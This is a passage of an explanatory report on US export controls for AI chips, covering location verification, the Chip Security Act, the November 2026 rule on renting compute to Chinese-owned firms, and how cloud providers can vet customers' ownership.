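Stealing the key would defeat the check completely, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer in the name of a chip in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and very hard to remove, although a determined attacker with specialised tools might extract them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy. Avellar points out that an attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

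Some of these attacks are much harder than others. A small reseller is unlikely to be able to extract keys from thousands of chips, but a government laboratory might be. IAPS concluded that combining the checks with a chip registry would probably make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state buyers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a version of this check called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as optional software for data centre operators. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software also tracks power use, workload and faults, according to PC Guide. Martin reports that the tool is free, its code is open source, and it can use cryptography to verify that a chip has not been tampered with.

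On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data centre chips and that the number was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier reported a narrower rule that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

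The coverage is still small, given that Megaspeed's reported purchases alone exceed 100,000 chips. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it may not cover a trading company that never intends to run the chips. Nvidia can impose conditions on its own customers much more easily than on companies that buy from them, as Megaspeed's imports after the sales ban suggest.

Operators can see the data and use it to show BIS the identity and location of their chips during an audit. Nvidia presumably sees the location measurements too, since its servers help make them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement does not specify whether BIS will receive data outside audits. The announcement also omits a start date, the chip models covered and the consequences of refusing.

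Voltgrid News reports secondhand that Nvidia supports the signed self-reporting behind the tool only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. That would leave out the A100s, H100s and H200s found in several of the smuggling cases. A technical fix may be possible for some of them, since Avellar mentions a basic prototype of delay-based checking on the H100.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make voluntary checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The original version called for a location verification mechanism on controlled chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, location pings are only one of the mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose.

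Under that version, the department would have up to one year after enactment to require such a mechanism on covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The text Rehman quotes requires "reliable verification" only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the date of enactment. Those qualifications give the department considerable room to accept something weaker than daily location checks. A chip already abroad would apparently come under the rule only when it was next re-exported or transferred.

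The bill also says that it must not be interpreted as requiring features that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (software that disables a chip outside an approved area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, quotes this clause in defence of the bill.

The Act was close to becoming law on 9 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill the week before. The negotiated text came out on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that it included the Chip Security Act and was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Negotiators may have changed the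 March wording. If the one-year deadline is still in the text and the bill becomes law this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

### Objections from manufacturers and customers

Much of the argument about security concerns kill switches. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors (hidden ways into a system), because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong argument against giving anyone the power to shut down chips remotely, but a location check does not need that power. The Action Fund adds that the software would be open to view and under the owner's control, and that it could use channels that operators already use to manage their machines. Some risk remains, because attackers can probe any program that accepts messages from outside. A data centre that keeps its servers off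 the internet would also have to open an outside connection.

Customers may also worry that location checks are a first step toward restricting how their chips run. They have some reason to, since IAPS's own paper discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if its location could not be verified. The clause in the Chip Security Act prevents the Act from requiring this, but a later Congress could change the law.

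On privacy, supporters reply that a bare timing check shows only roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data it is processing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an even more private design, in which the chip works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence is harder to defend on privacy grounds because it also monitors workload and power use. A neocloud might reasonably object to letting its supplier see how busy its machines are. Nvidia could reduce this concern by offering a version that reports only identity and location.

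The greatest drawback of location checks may be the loss of foreign customers' trust. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Some in the industry fear that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if American chips come with surveillance.

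A buyer who can prove where its chips are may find it easier to get more of them. IAPS suggested that location checks could reduce the need for licence requirements covering whole countries. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained that honest Malaysian buyers now faced another layer of compliance. Whether the promise would help depends on BIS, which has not said that it will treat users of the tool more favourably.

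The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America. "Infeasible" is hard to defend now that Nvidia requires some customers to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. "Untested" is a better objection, since nobody has published a trial in which a well-funded opponent tried to fool the tool on a large scale.

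### Using signals to choose where to send inspectors

A location check can be useful even if it never proves that a chip is in China. IAPS lists several patterns that could justify a closer look, including chips that stop reporting or report impossible positions, though nearly all of these patterns can also have an innocent cause.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
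| A new chip never answers | It is waiting for a building or power | The buyer shipped it on unopened |
| A chip stops answering | Repair, power cut or network fault | It has left the site |
| The delay changes and stays different | The operator changed its network connection | Someone moved the chip |
| The delay is too long to show the country | Congestion or a distant landmark | Someone is slowing the reply |

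The number of silent chips helps distinguish these explanations. At the failure rate recorded at the American supercomputing centre, a site with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year. If 200 of them went silent and stayed that way, broken hardware would be a poor explanation. A network fault would probably affect the whole site at once and end within days.

This could save inspectors many trips. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, four of them empty, inspectors had to visit 105 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one empty site. Suppose instead that every chip had to respond to a daily check, and that the chips at 12 sites had not responded for a week. Unless the smugglers had faked the replies, the four empty sites would be among those 12, and inspectors could visit all 12.

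Before travelling, inspectors could ask for a live video inspection, of which Avellar describes two forms. In one, fixed cameras watch the equipment continuously, each in view of another that would record any tampering. In the other, an auditor directs a member of staff through the building by video, choosing which racks to open and asking for unplanned actions, such as holding up a code, to make it harder to substitute a recorded or AI-generated feed. Unlike a location check, video can show chips that are still in their boxes. Avellar rates both forms as less effective than an in-person visit, so they are better for clearing up innocent faults than for settling a serious suspicion.

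None of this works if owners can choose not to install the software. BIS would need a registry of the chips that should respond, a deadline for each new chip's first response, and a rule requiring owners to explain any long gap in responses. Without these, BIS could not tell a smuggled chip from one whose lawful owner had never installed the software.

Even then, a chip in China that didn't respond would go on working, and BIS would be unlikely to recover it. The practical benefit is that BIS could quickly identify the last registered owner. If chips had been required to respond within a week of delivery, the first missing responses might have come early enough to stop some of the alleged Supermicro shipments of spring 2025.

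## When does renting out chips need a US licence?

Inspections and location checks can show where a chip is, but not who is using it over the internet. Until November 2026, data centres outside the United States could generally rent chips to Chinese companies without a US licence. They now need one to supply computing power equivalent to about 758 H100s or more. Smaller rentals still don't need a licence, and rentals from data centres inside the United States apparently don't either.

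### Why the old rules did not cover rented chips

BIS left rented computing capacity outside the EAR in its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 (written answers about how it reads its own rules). Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS also saw no export when a company ran software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

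But BIS can regulate the export or re-export that takes a rented chip to Malaysia, based on what the chip will be used for. The November 2026 rule does this by requiring a licence for the chips themselves if the person shipping or transferring them knows that a data centre will use them to serve certain customers. It does not declare remote access to be an export. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position considerably without entirely overturning it.

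### A bill to control access itself

Some members of Congress want to give BIS a more direct power. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes his argument that the existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*), and the House passed Lawler's bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate had apparently passed neither by mid-November.

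The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* adds remote access to the activities the 2018 Act covers, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but it does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

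The Act would restrict rentals only if the Commerce Department wrote rules to do so. The department would have to tell two congressional committees what risk the rules addressed, how they addressed it and how they might affect the American economy, but it would not need the committees' approval. The Act would mainly help BIS by letting it regulate the rental itself, without having to find a shipment or transfer to which a licence requirement could apply.

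### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published three days later. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise it. BIS says it wants to stop companies from D:5 countries and Macau from using foreign data centres to train and run advanced models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and similar activities.

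The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence when all of the following are true:

- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology.
- That person knows that a data centre will use the item to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.
- The computing power is for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

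The person must have this knowledge, in the EAR's usual sense, at the time of the transaction. Under the rule, exporters and data centres are expected to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

The licence rules also cover indirect access. If a data centre rents chips to a Singaporean reseller knowing that the reseller will pass the capacity on to a company in Shenzhen, it needs a licence whenever it would need one to rent to the Shenzhen company directly.

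The 2023 headquarters test applied to the company receiving the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider in a third country. The new rule extends the test to customers that rent the chips. It therefore covers a German software firm with a parent in Shanghai, but may not cover a company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore with no parent elsewhere. The due diligence duty is somewhat broader than the licence test because it also covers ownership and control.

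Goods made abroad normally fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also denies this allowance to companies that re-export or transfer chips if there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

BIS will review applications to rent out chips case by case. A data centre that wants to rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company therefore does not face a presumption of denial, although the Chinese company would if it wanted to own the same chips there. One reason for treating rentals more leniently is that the owner can cut off the customer's access. How strict the rule is in practice will depend largely on which applications BIS approves.

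### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

One H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is 757.96. A data centre can therefore supply 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. The number of chips is much smaller for newer models. The following figures use the speeds Nvidia publishes for each chip:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold | Equipment |
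|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 3 racks of 72 chips |

A single rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would come close to the threshold or exceed it, depending on which of the company's two advertised speeds is used.

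The threshold would have covered some of the reported deals. INF Tech had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which would be nearly eight times the limit if they were GB200s. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives used about 2,400 chips. Their rental was more than three times the limit if the chips were H100s, but just under it, at 11,980,800 TPP, if they were A100s.

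A customer below the threshold can still do research, adapt existing models and run modest commercial services, but training a leading model from scratch at one provider would be impractical. If the customer rented 757 H100s and ran them at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for training, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the customer could repeat that 2020 run in about 12 days. A run 100 times larger would take more than three years.

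The limit is tighter for newer chips than the table suggests. The GB300's TPP is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers, which gives it its highest score under the legal measure. In 16-bit arithmetic, 200 GB300s do only about two-thirds as much work as 757 H100s.

TPP also measures speed, not total computing, so the length of the rental apparently doesn't matter. Renting 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, but renting 700 for a year does not, even though the year-long rental provides more than 300 times as much computing.

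**Linked data centres.** The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres to stop operators avoiding the threshold by splitting chips between buildings. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each supply 400 H100s to a Chinese company together provide about 12.7 million TPP, which requires a licence. Most cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how close a connection must be to count. The rule may not catch a customer who rents from several unrelated providers, since none of them sees the total.

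It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, each would use about 1.6 million TPP, but together they would use 15.8 million. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting customers separately. But Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which suggests counting customers together. The firm suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and how computing power is counted towards it.

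### New customers and existing ones

A data centre's customers change much more often than its chips. If the rule applied only when chips were delivered, an operator could buy them for local customers and rent them to a Chinese company the following month. BIS closes this gap by treating the later change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence.

For example, a neocloud in Osaka buys 1,000 H100s to serve Japanese companies. Neither the supplier nor the neocloud needs a licence. Eight months later the neocloud leases 800 of the chips to a Chinese-owned company. The chips have not moved and the supplier has done nothing wrong, but the neocloud now needs a licence. It also seems to need one if an existing Chinese customer expands from 700 to 800 H100s, or if a Chinese company takes over a large European customer.

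The duty can fall on the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer, even if that party had no role in the original export. It therefore covers second-hand chips and chips bought years ago. An operator has to keep track of who owns its customers for as long as it rents out the equipment.

Data centres that were already supplying covered customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. This threat is serious for a neocloud that depends on a steady supply of new chips, but it would matter less to a company that had all the chips it needed or could buy more through someone else, as Megaspeed appears to have done after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

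### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also avoids disrupting many ordinary services, since a Chinese-owned shopping site may need a lot of computing power near its customers in Southeast Asia.

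However, the same chip can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. To know whether the exemption applies, a provider must rely on the customer's description of its work or find a way to monitor that work. Large internet companies are well placed to abuse the exemption because many of them run huge recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models. Such a company could truthfully declare a recommender system and then use part of the same cluster for something else.

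### The extra licence for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. This requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, and it has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A Malaysian cloud company that wants 80 H100s for Malaysian hospitals therefore needs a licence, even though it could rent out all 80 to a Chinese company without triggering the remote-access provision.

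Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the party supplying the chips files reports, which are due monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. American cloud companies can therefore expand in Johor without waiting for a licence, unlike their local competitors. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American company in Johor still needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

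A reasonable argument for the exemption is that American courts can reach an American parent company. But an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is honest. In the Florida smuggling case, the defendants allegedly bought their chips through a company in Tampa. A smuggler could try to set up an American parent for a Malaysian buyer, and the monthly reports would then be one of the few obstacles.

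BIS says it chose the countries because of their risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not set out the evidence for each country. The outlet is small, but the criticism is fair. The four Southeast Asian countries all appear in known smuggling investigations, so outsiders can guess at the reasons. Brazil does not appear in the best-known cases, so buyers there have more reason to ask why their country is on the list.

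The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. This gives Malaysia and its neighbours a reason to police their own data centres.

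### Data centres inside the United States

The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", while its background section refers to data centres "wherever located". Taken alone, the second phrase might seem to include a data centre in Virginia. But section 744.24 applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys chips for a site in Virginia does none of these, so it can apparently rent them to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule. (Separate sanctions restrict services to some other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.)

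BIS can more easily tolerate rentals in the United States because American investigators can demand an American provider's records and a court can order the provider to stop. But these powers don't prevent a customer from training a model and taking it to China. The November rule also removed the control on model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced, so it is easier to export a trained model than the chips used to train it. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because its definition covers any item under US jurisdiction, including chips that have never left the country.

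The two licence requirements overlap in ways that are easiest to see from examples:

| Situation | Is a licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No, if this is all it supplies to covered customers |
| A Japanese data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, under the remote-access provision |
| A Malaysian company buys 80 H100s for local customers | Yes, under the country requirement |
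| An American company installs 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for European customers | No, if the supplier files the reports |
| An American company in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, under the remote-access provision |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Apparently not |

### Were earlier rentals legal?

Most observers had assumed Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad before November 2026. In *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, Stanciuc (2026) describes such rentals in Thailand and Malaysia as legal until then. But Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

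Data centre operators that relied on BIS's published statements would have strong grounds to object if BIS later treated their rentals as violations. BIS published its view in 2009 and again in 2014. In guidance on 31 May 2026, it told genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR that they did not have to stop ongoing use (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

However, the 2023 headquarters test required a licence for chips destined "for" a Chinese-owned company. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 chips solely to serve one Chinese tenant, which chose the equipment and leased it for its whole useful life, BIS might argue that the chips had been for the tenant all along. The argument is more plausible for a building dedicated to one customer than for an ordinary cloud service that rents by the hour. Whether it succeeds matters for penalties because the maximum fine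 depends on the value of the transaction, and a large data centre can contain chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Does BIS have the legal authority?

The 2018 Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, but doesn't mention remote access. Anyone challenging the rule could point out that Lawler and other supporters of the Remote Access Security Act wanted it because they believed existing controls didn't cover remote access. The House had less need to vote for the bill if BIS already had that power.

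BIS can answer that it is regulating chips, as it always has. It calls the new provision "a logical extension of existing controls", and it has long required licences for goods that are dangerous only in certain uses. The argument is strongest when an exporter ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company, because there is a physical export and BIS is only asking about its purpose.

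The argument is weaker when the chips are already abroad and only the customer renting them changes. Under the EAR, a change in end use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, which gives BIS a basis for its position. But the chips still perform the same kind of calculations in the same building under the same owner, so a court might doubt that a transfer has taken place.

BIS's legal authority is weakest over existing rentals, where even the tenant stays the same. This may be why BIS threatens operators who miss the rule's 90-day deadline with future restrictions instead of simply calling their continued service a violation. BIS clearly has the power to restrict future shipments to them.

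A successful lawsuit is unlikely in any case, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from most of the usual procedures for making and challenging federal rules, and a neocloud that needs American chips has little to gain from suing the agency that licenses them.

### An unusual author

The Bureau of Industry and Security openly credited the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

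The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that Commerce was also finishing a rule on the subject, according to two people familiar with the process, and that the rule could help answer criticism of the department. It is not publicly known how much of that work survives in the published version. The announcement seems to reflect the same rivalry that surfaced over Megaspeed, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had "the pen".

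Who wrote the rule probably has little effect on its validity, since BIS formally issued it, but it could affect how well the rule works. BIS officials will have to answer companies' questions about linked data centres and recommender systems, decide on applications and investigate violations under a text that other departments wrote.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang. He had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and testified to the Senate in December as the company's former head. The scandal may also explain the rule's timing, but it was not the origin of the idea, because BIS had been asking for comments on cloud computing since 2023. The rule doesn't name Megaspeed.

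### China's reaction and the comment period

China's foreign ministry objected the day after the release, calling the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" refers to the rule's reach outside the United States. A Malaysian company may now need American permission to rent a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer, even though no party to the deal is American. The US has claimed this kind of authority over chips since 2022, but the new rule extends it to service contracts between foreign companies.

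The commerce ministry went further and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused the United States of departing from an understanding between the two presidents and asked to resolve the dispute through consultation. Stanciuc notes that the statement came days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, and that the two countries' tariff truce was set to end in January.

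Companies and governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on many industries and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations. Existing rentals will need a licence once the 90-day period ends, 29 days after comments close, which leaves little time to change the rule first. The tariff truce runs out in the same month, so Washington and Beijing could bargain over the rule before BIS has decided how to revise it.

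## How can a cloud provider establish who its customer is?

The licence test for rented chips depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which an order form doesn't reliably show. Banks have faced the same problem for decades. Many countries require them to vet their clients and report suspicious transactions to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, a practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes how the US Commerce Department set out to extend KYC to cloud companies. The department never finished, so providers have to build their own procedure from export guidance, banking practice and the unfinished proposal.

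### Identity and ownership

Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s for six months from a neocloud in Johor to train a language model. The order is more than two and a half times the licence threshold. The neocloud needs a licence if the customer's ultimate parent is in China, but not if the parent is in Japan.

The neocloud starts by collecting the company's registration number, address and directors' names, and proof that the person placing the order is authorized to sign for the company. It should look these up in Singapore's company register, since a customer can alter its own copies of the records. This step is quick, but it proves only that the company exists.

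The neocloud next checks who owns the customer. Suppose the register shows that the founder holds 40% of the shares and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands holds 60%. Shareholder registers there are generally not public, so the neocloud has to ask the customer who owns the holding company, and then who owns each owner in turn, until it reaches the people or the company at the top.

A cloud provider is looking for both a customer's beneficial owner, who is a person, and its parent company, which is the subject of the licence test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule for cloud companies, defined a beneficial owner as someone who exercises substantial control over a customer or holds at least 25% of it. A subsidiary of a Shanghai-listed company with thousands of small shareholders might have no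 individual who owns 25%, even though its parent is plainly Chinese.

The 25% threshold can also miss people who own their stake through another company. If someone owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer, their indirect share is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, which is just below the threshold even though they control the holding company's entire 40% vote. The "substantial control" test is meant to cover such cases, but it requires judgement, and BIS asked for comments on what the phrase should mean.

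Checking an American customer is not necessarily easier. The Trump administration has eliminated most beneficial-ownership reporting in the United States, according to *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026). Banks must still ask their business customers who their beneficial owners are. The Treasury's financial crimes unit proposed in November to change how often banks collect this information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

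### Lists, purpose and payment

The neocloud then compares the names of the customer, its owners and its directors with official lists of restricted parties. Treasury sanctions generally forbid services as well as goods, so a confirmed match on a Treasury sanctions list usually ends the deal. The Entity List affects a rental less directly, but a match is still a strong reason to stop and get legal advice.

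Names are hard to match, especially when a Chinese company's name has several English spellings. If a provider has 10,000 customers and its software wrongly flags 1% of them, staff must clear about 100 false alarms. If it screens only its 50 largest customers this closely, it can expect about one false alarm every two rounds of screening.

A company can also belong to a listed firm without appearing on a list itself. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains that a seller who had reason to suspect such an owner but could not establish the ownership percentages had to resolve the doubt or obtain authorisation before going ahead. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule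 until 9 November 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension. A provider therefore has to check whether the rule is in force when it takes an order.

The customer should also explain what it will do with the chips, where its engineers work and whether anyone else will use the capacity. The neocloud can check the answers against the size of the order. Two thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed for 180 days would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 40 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An order that size is plausible for a company building its own large model, but it would be very odd for a firm with eight employees that wants to adapt an existing model to answer customers' emails.

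In the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud providers to be wary of helping to train models with controlled weights for companies based outside a list of favoured countries. BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, so the warning no longer applies to anything.

Payment is probably the best evidence of who the customer is. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the order would cost about $17.3 million. A small company must be able to explain where that much money comes from. If an unrelated firm in Hong Kong pays the bill, the neocloud can investigate that firm next.

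Network addresses are weaker evidence. Regular logins from Shenzhen would contradict a claim that all the engineers work in Singapore, but a single login might only mean someone was travelling. Virtual private networks can also hide a user's location.

### What the provider can see once work begins

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the part cloud companies could play in regulating AI, concludes that providers already hold most of the non-confidential information needed to estimate how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference.

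The upper limit on computing comes straight from the bill:

maximum operations = number of chips × seconds rented × peak speed of each chip

For the Singapore order, this gives 2,000 chips × 15,552,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The customer can't exceed this limit with any software, though using 8-bit arithmetic would double it. If the provider can also measure how busy the chips are, it can estimate how many operations the customer actually ran.

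To distinguish training from inference, the provider can look at network traffic. In a typical large training run, each group of chips works on a different batch of data, and then all the groups combine their results before starting the next batch. This creates heavy, regular traffic between machines for days or weeks, with much less traffic to the outside world. A chatbot service usually runs on smaller groups of chips, with little data passing between groups, and its outside traffic rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

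The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, and much of that work looks like inference.

| What the provider sees | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | What the computing was for |
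| Power use and chip activity | Whether the chips are busy | Which model they are running |
| Traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Whose job it is |
| Traffic to the outside | Whether a service seems to have many users | Who those users are |
| Logins and payments | Where administrators appear to be and who pays | Whether they act for someone else |

How much a provider can see depends on the product. A provider that manages the customer's software sees more than one that hands over whole machines ("bare metal"). With bare metal, the provider can still read its own power meters and network switches.

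A provider can't determine a model's purpose from any of these signals. It might notice that a customer who claimed to be training a recommender system, which the November rule exempts, has a workload that looks much more like language-model training. That would be grounds to ask questions, but the provider would need the customer's cooperation to be sure. Allison and Triolo likewise expected providers to depend on customers to tell them how they train and test models and whether they have had security breaches.

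### When the answers don't add up

Suppose the Singapore company never says who owns its holding company. The neocloud can't safely stop asking, because under the EAR someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it. It should pass the case to a compliance officer with the authority to refuse the order. That officer should not report to the sales team, given that a senior figure and a sales manager at Supermicro allegedly worked to lift compliance holds.

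The 2024 proposal would have required providers to set out in writing when they would refuse an account, what a customer could use while checks continued, when they would close an account, and how a legitimate customer who failed the checks could seek redress. In the Singapore case, the neocloud might offer fewer chips than the licence threshold while its checks continued, provided that the customer was not otherwise barred and the neocloud was not already supplying other Chinese companies. But the customer could start useful work on those chips, so this would hinder a dishonest customer less than a refusal would.

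Whatever the neocloud decides, it should keep the documents, the search results and the reasons for its decision. The EAR's record-keeping period is five years. The 2024 proposal required records to be kept for only two years after a customer closed or last used an account, which looks short because BIS's diversion cases generally take four or five years.

US law does not require cloud providers to report suspicious customers the way banks must. In 2024 BIS asked for comments on whether to require them to report warning signs, but it has not imposed that requirement. If the neocloud turns the Singapore company away, it can alert BIS voluntarily. If it doesn't, the company can take the same order to another provider, which will have to repeat the checks without the neocloud's findings.

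### The January 2024 proposal

The US attempt to make customer checks compulsory began as a measure against hackers. President Trump signed an order on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Hackers had been renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. The order followed the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. The department invited comments that September and received 21, but the effort stalled after industry objected.

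President Biden revived it in October 2023 with an executive order on AI, which added duties concerning foreign resellers and reporting on the training of large models. The following January, BIS proposed a single rule to implement both orders. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, BIS's technology supply chain office, founded in 2021, would have enforced the rule.

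American providers would have had to:

- collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and identify its beneficial owners;
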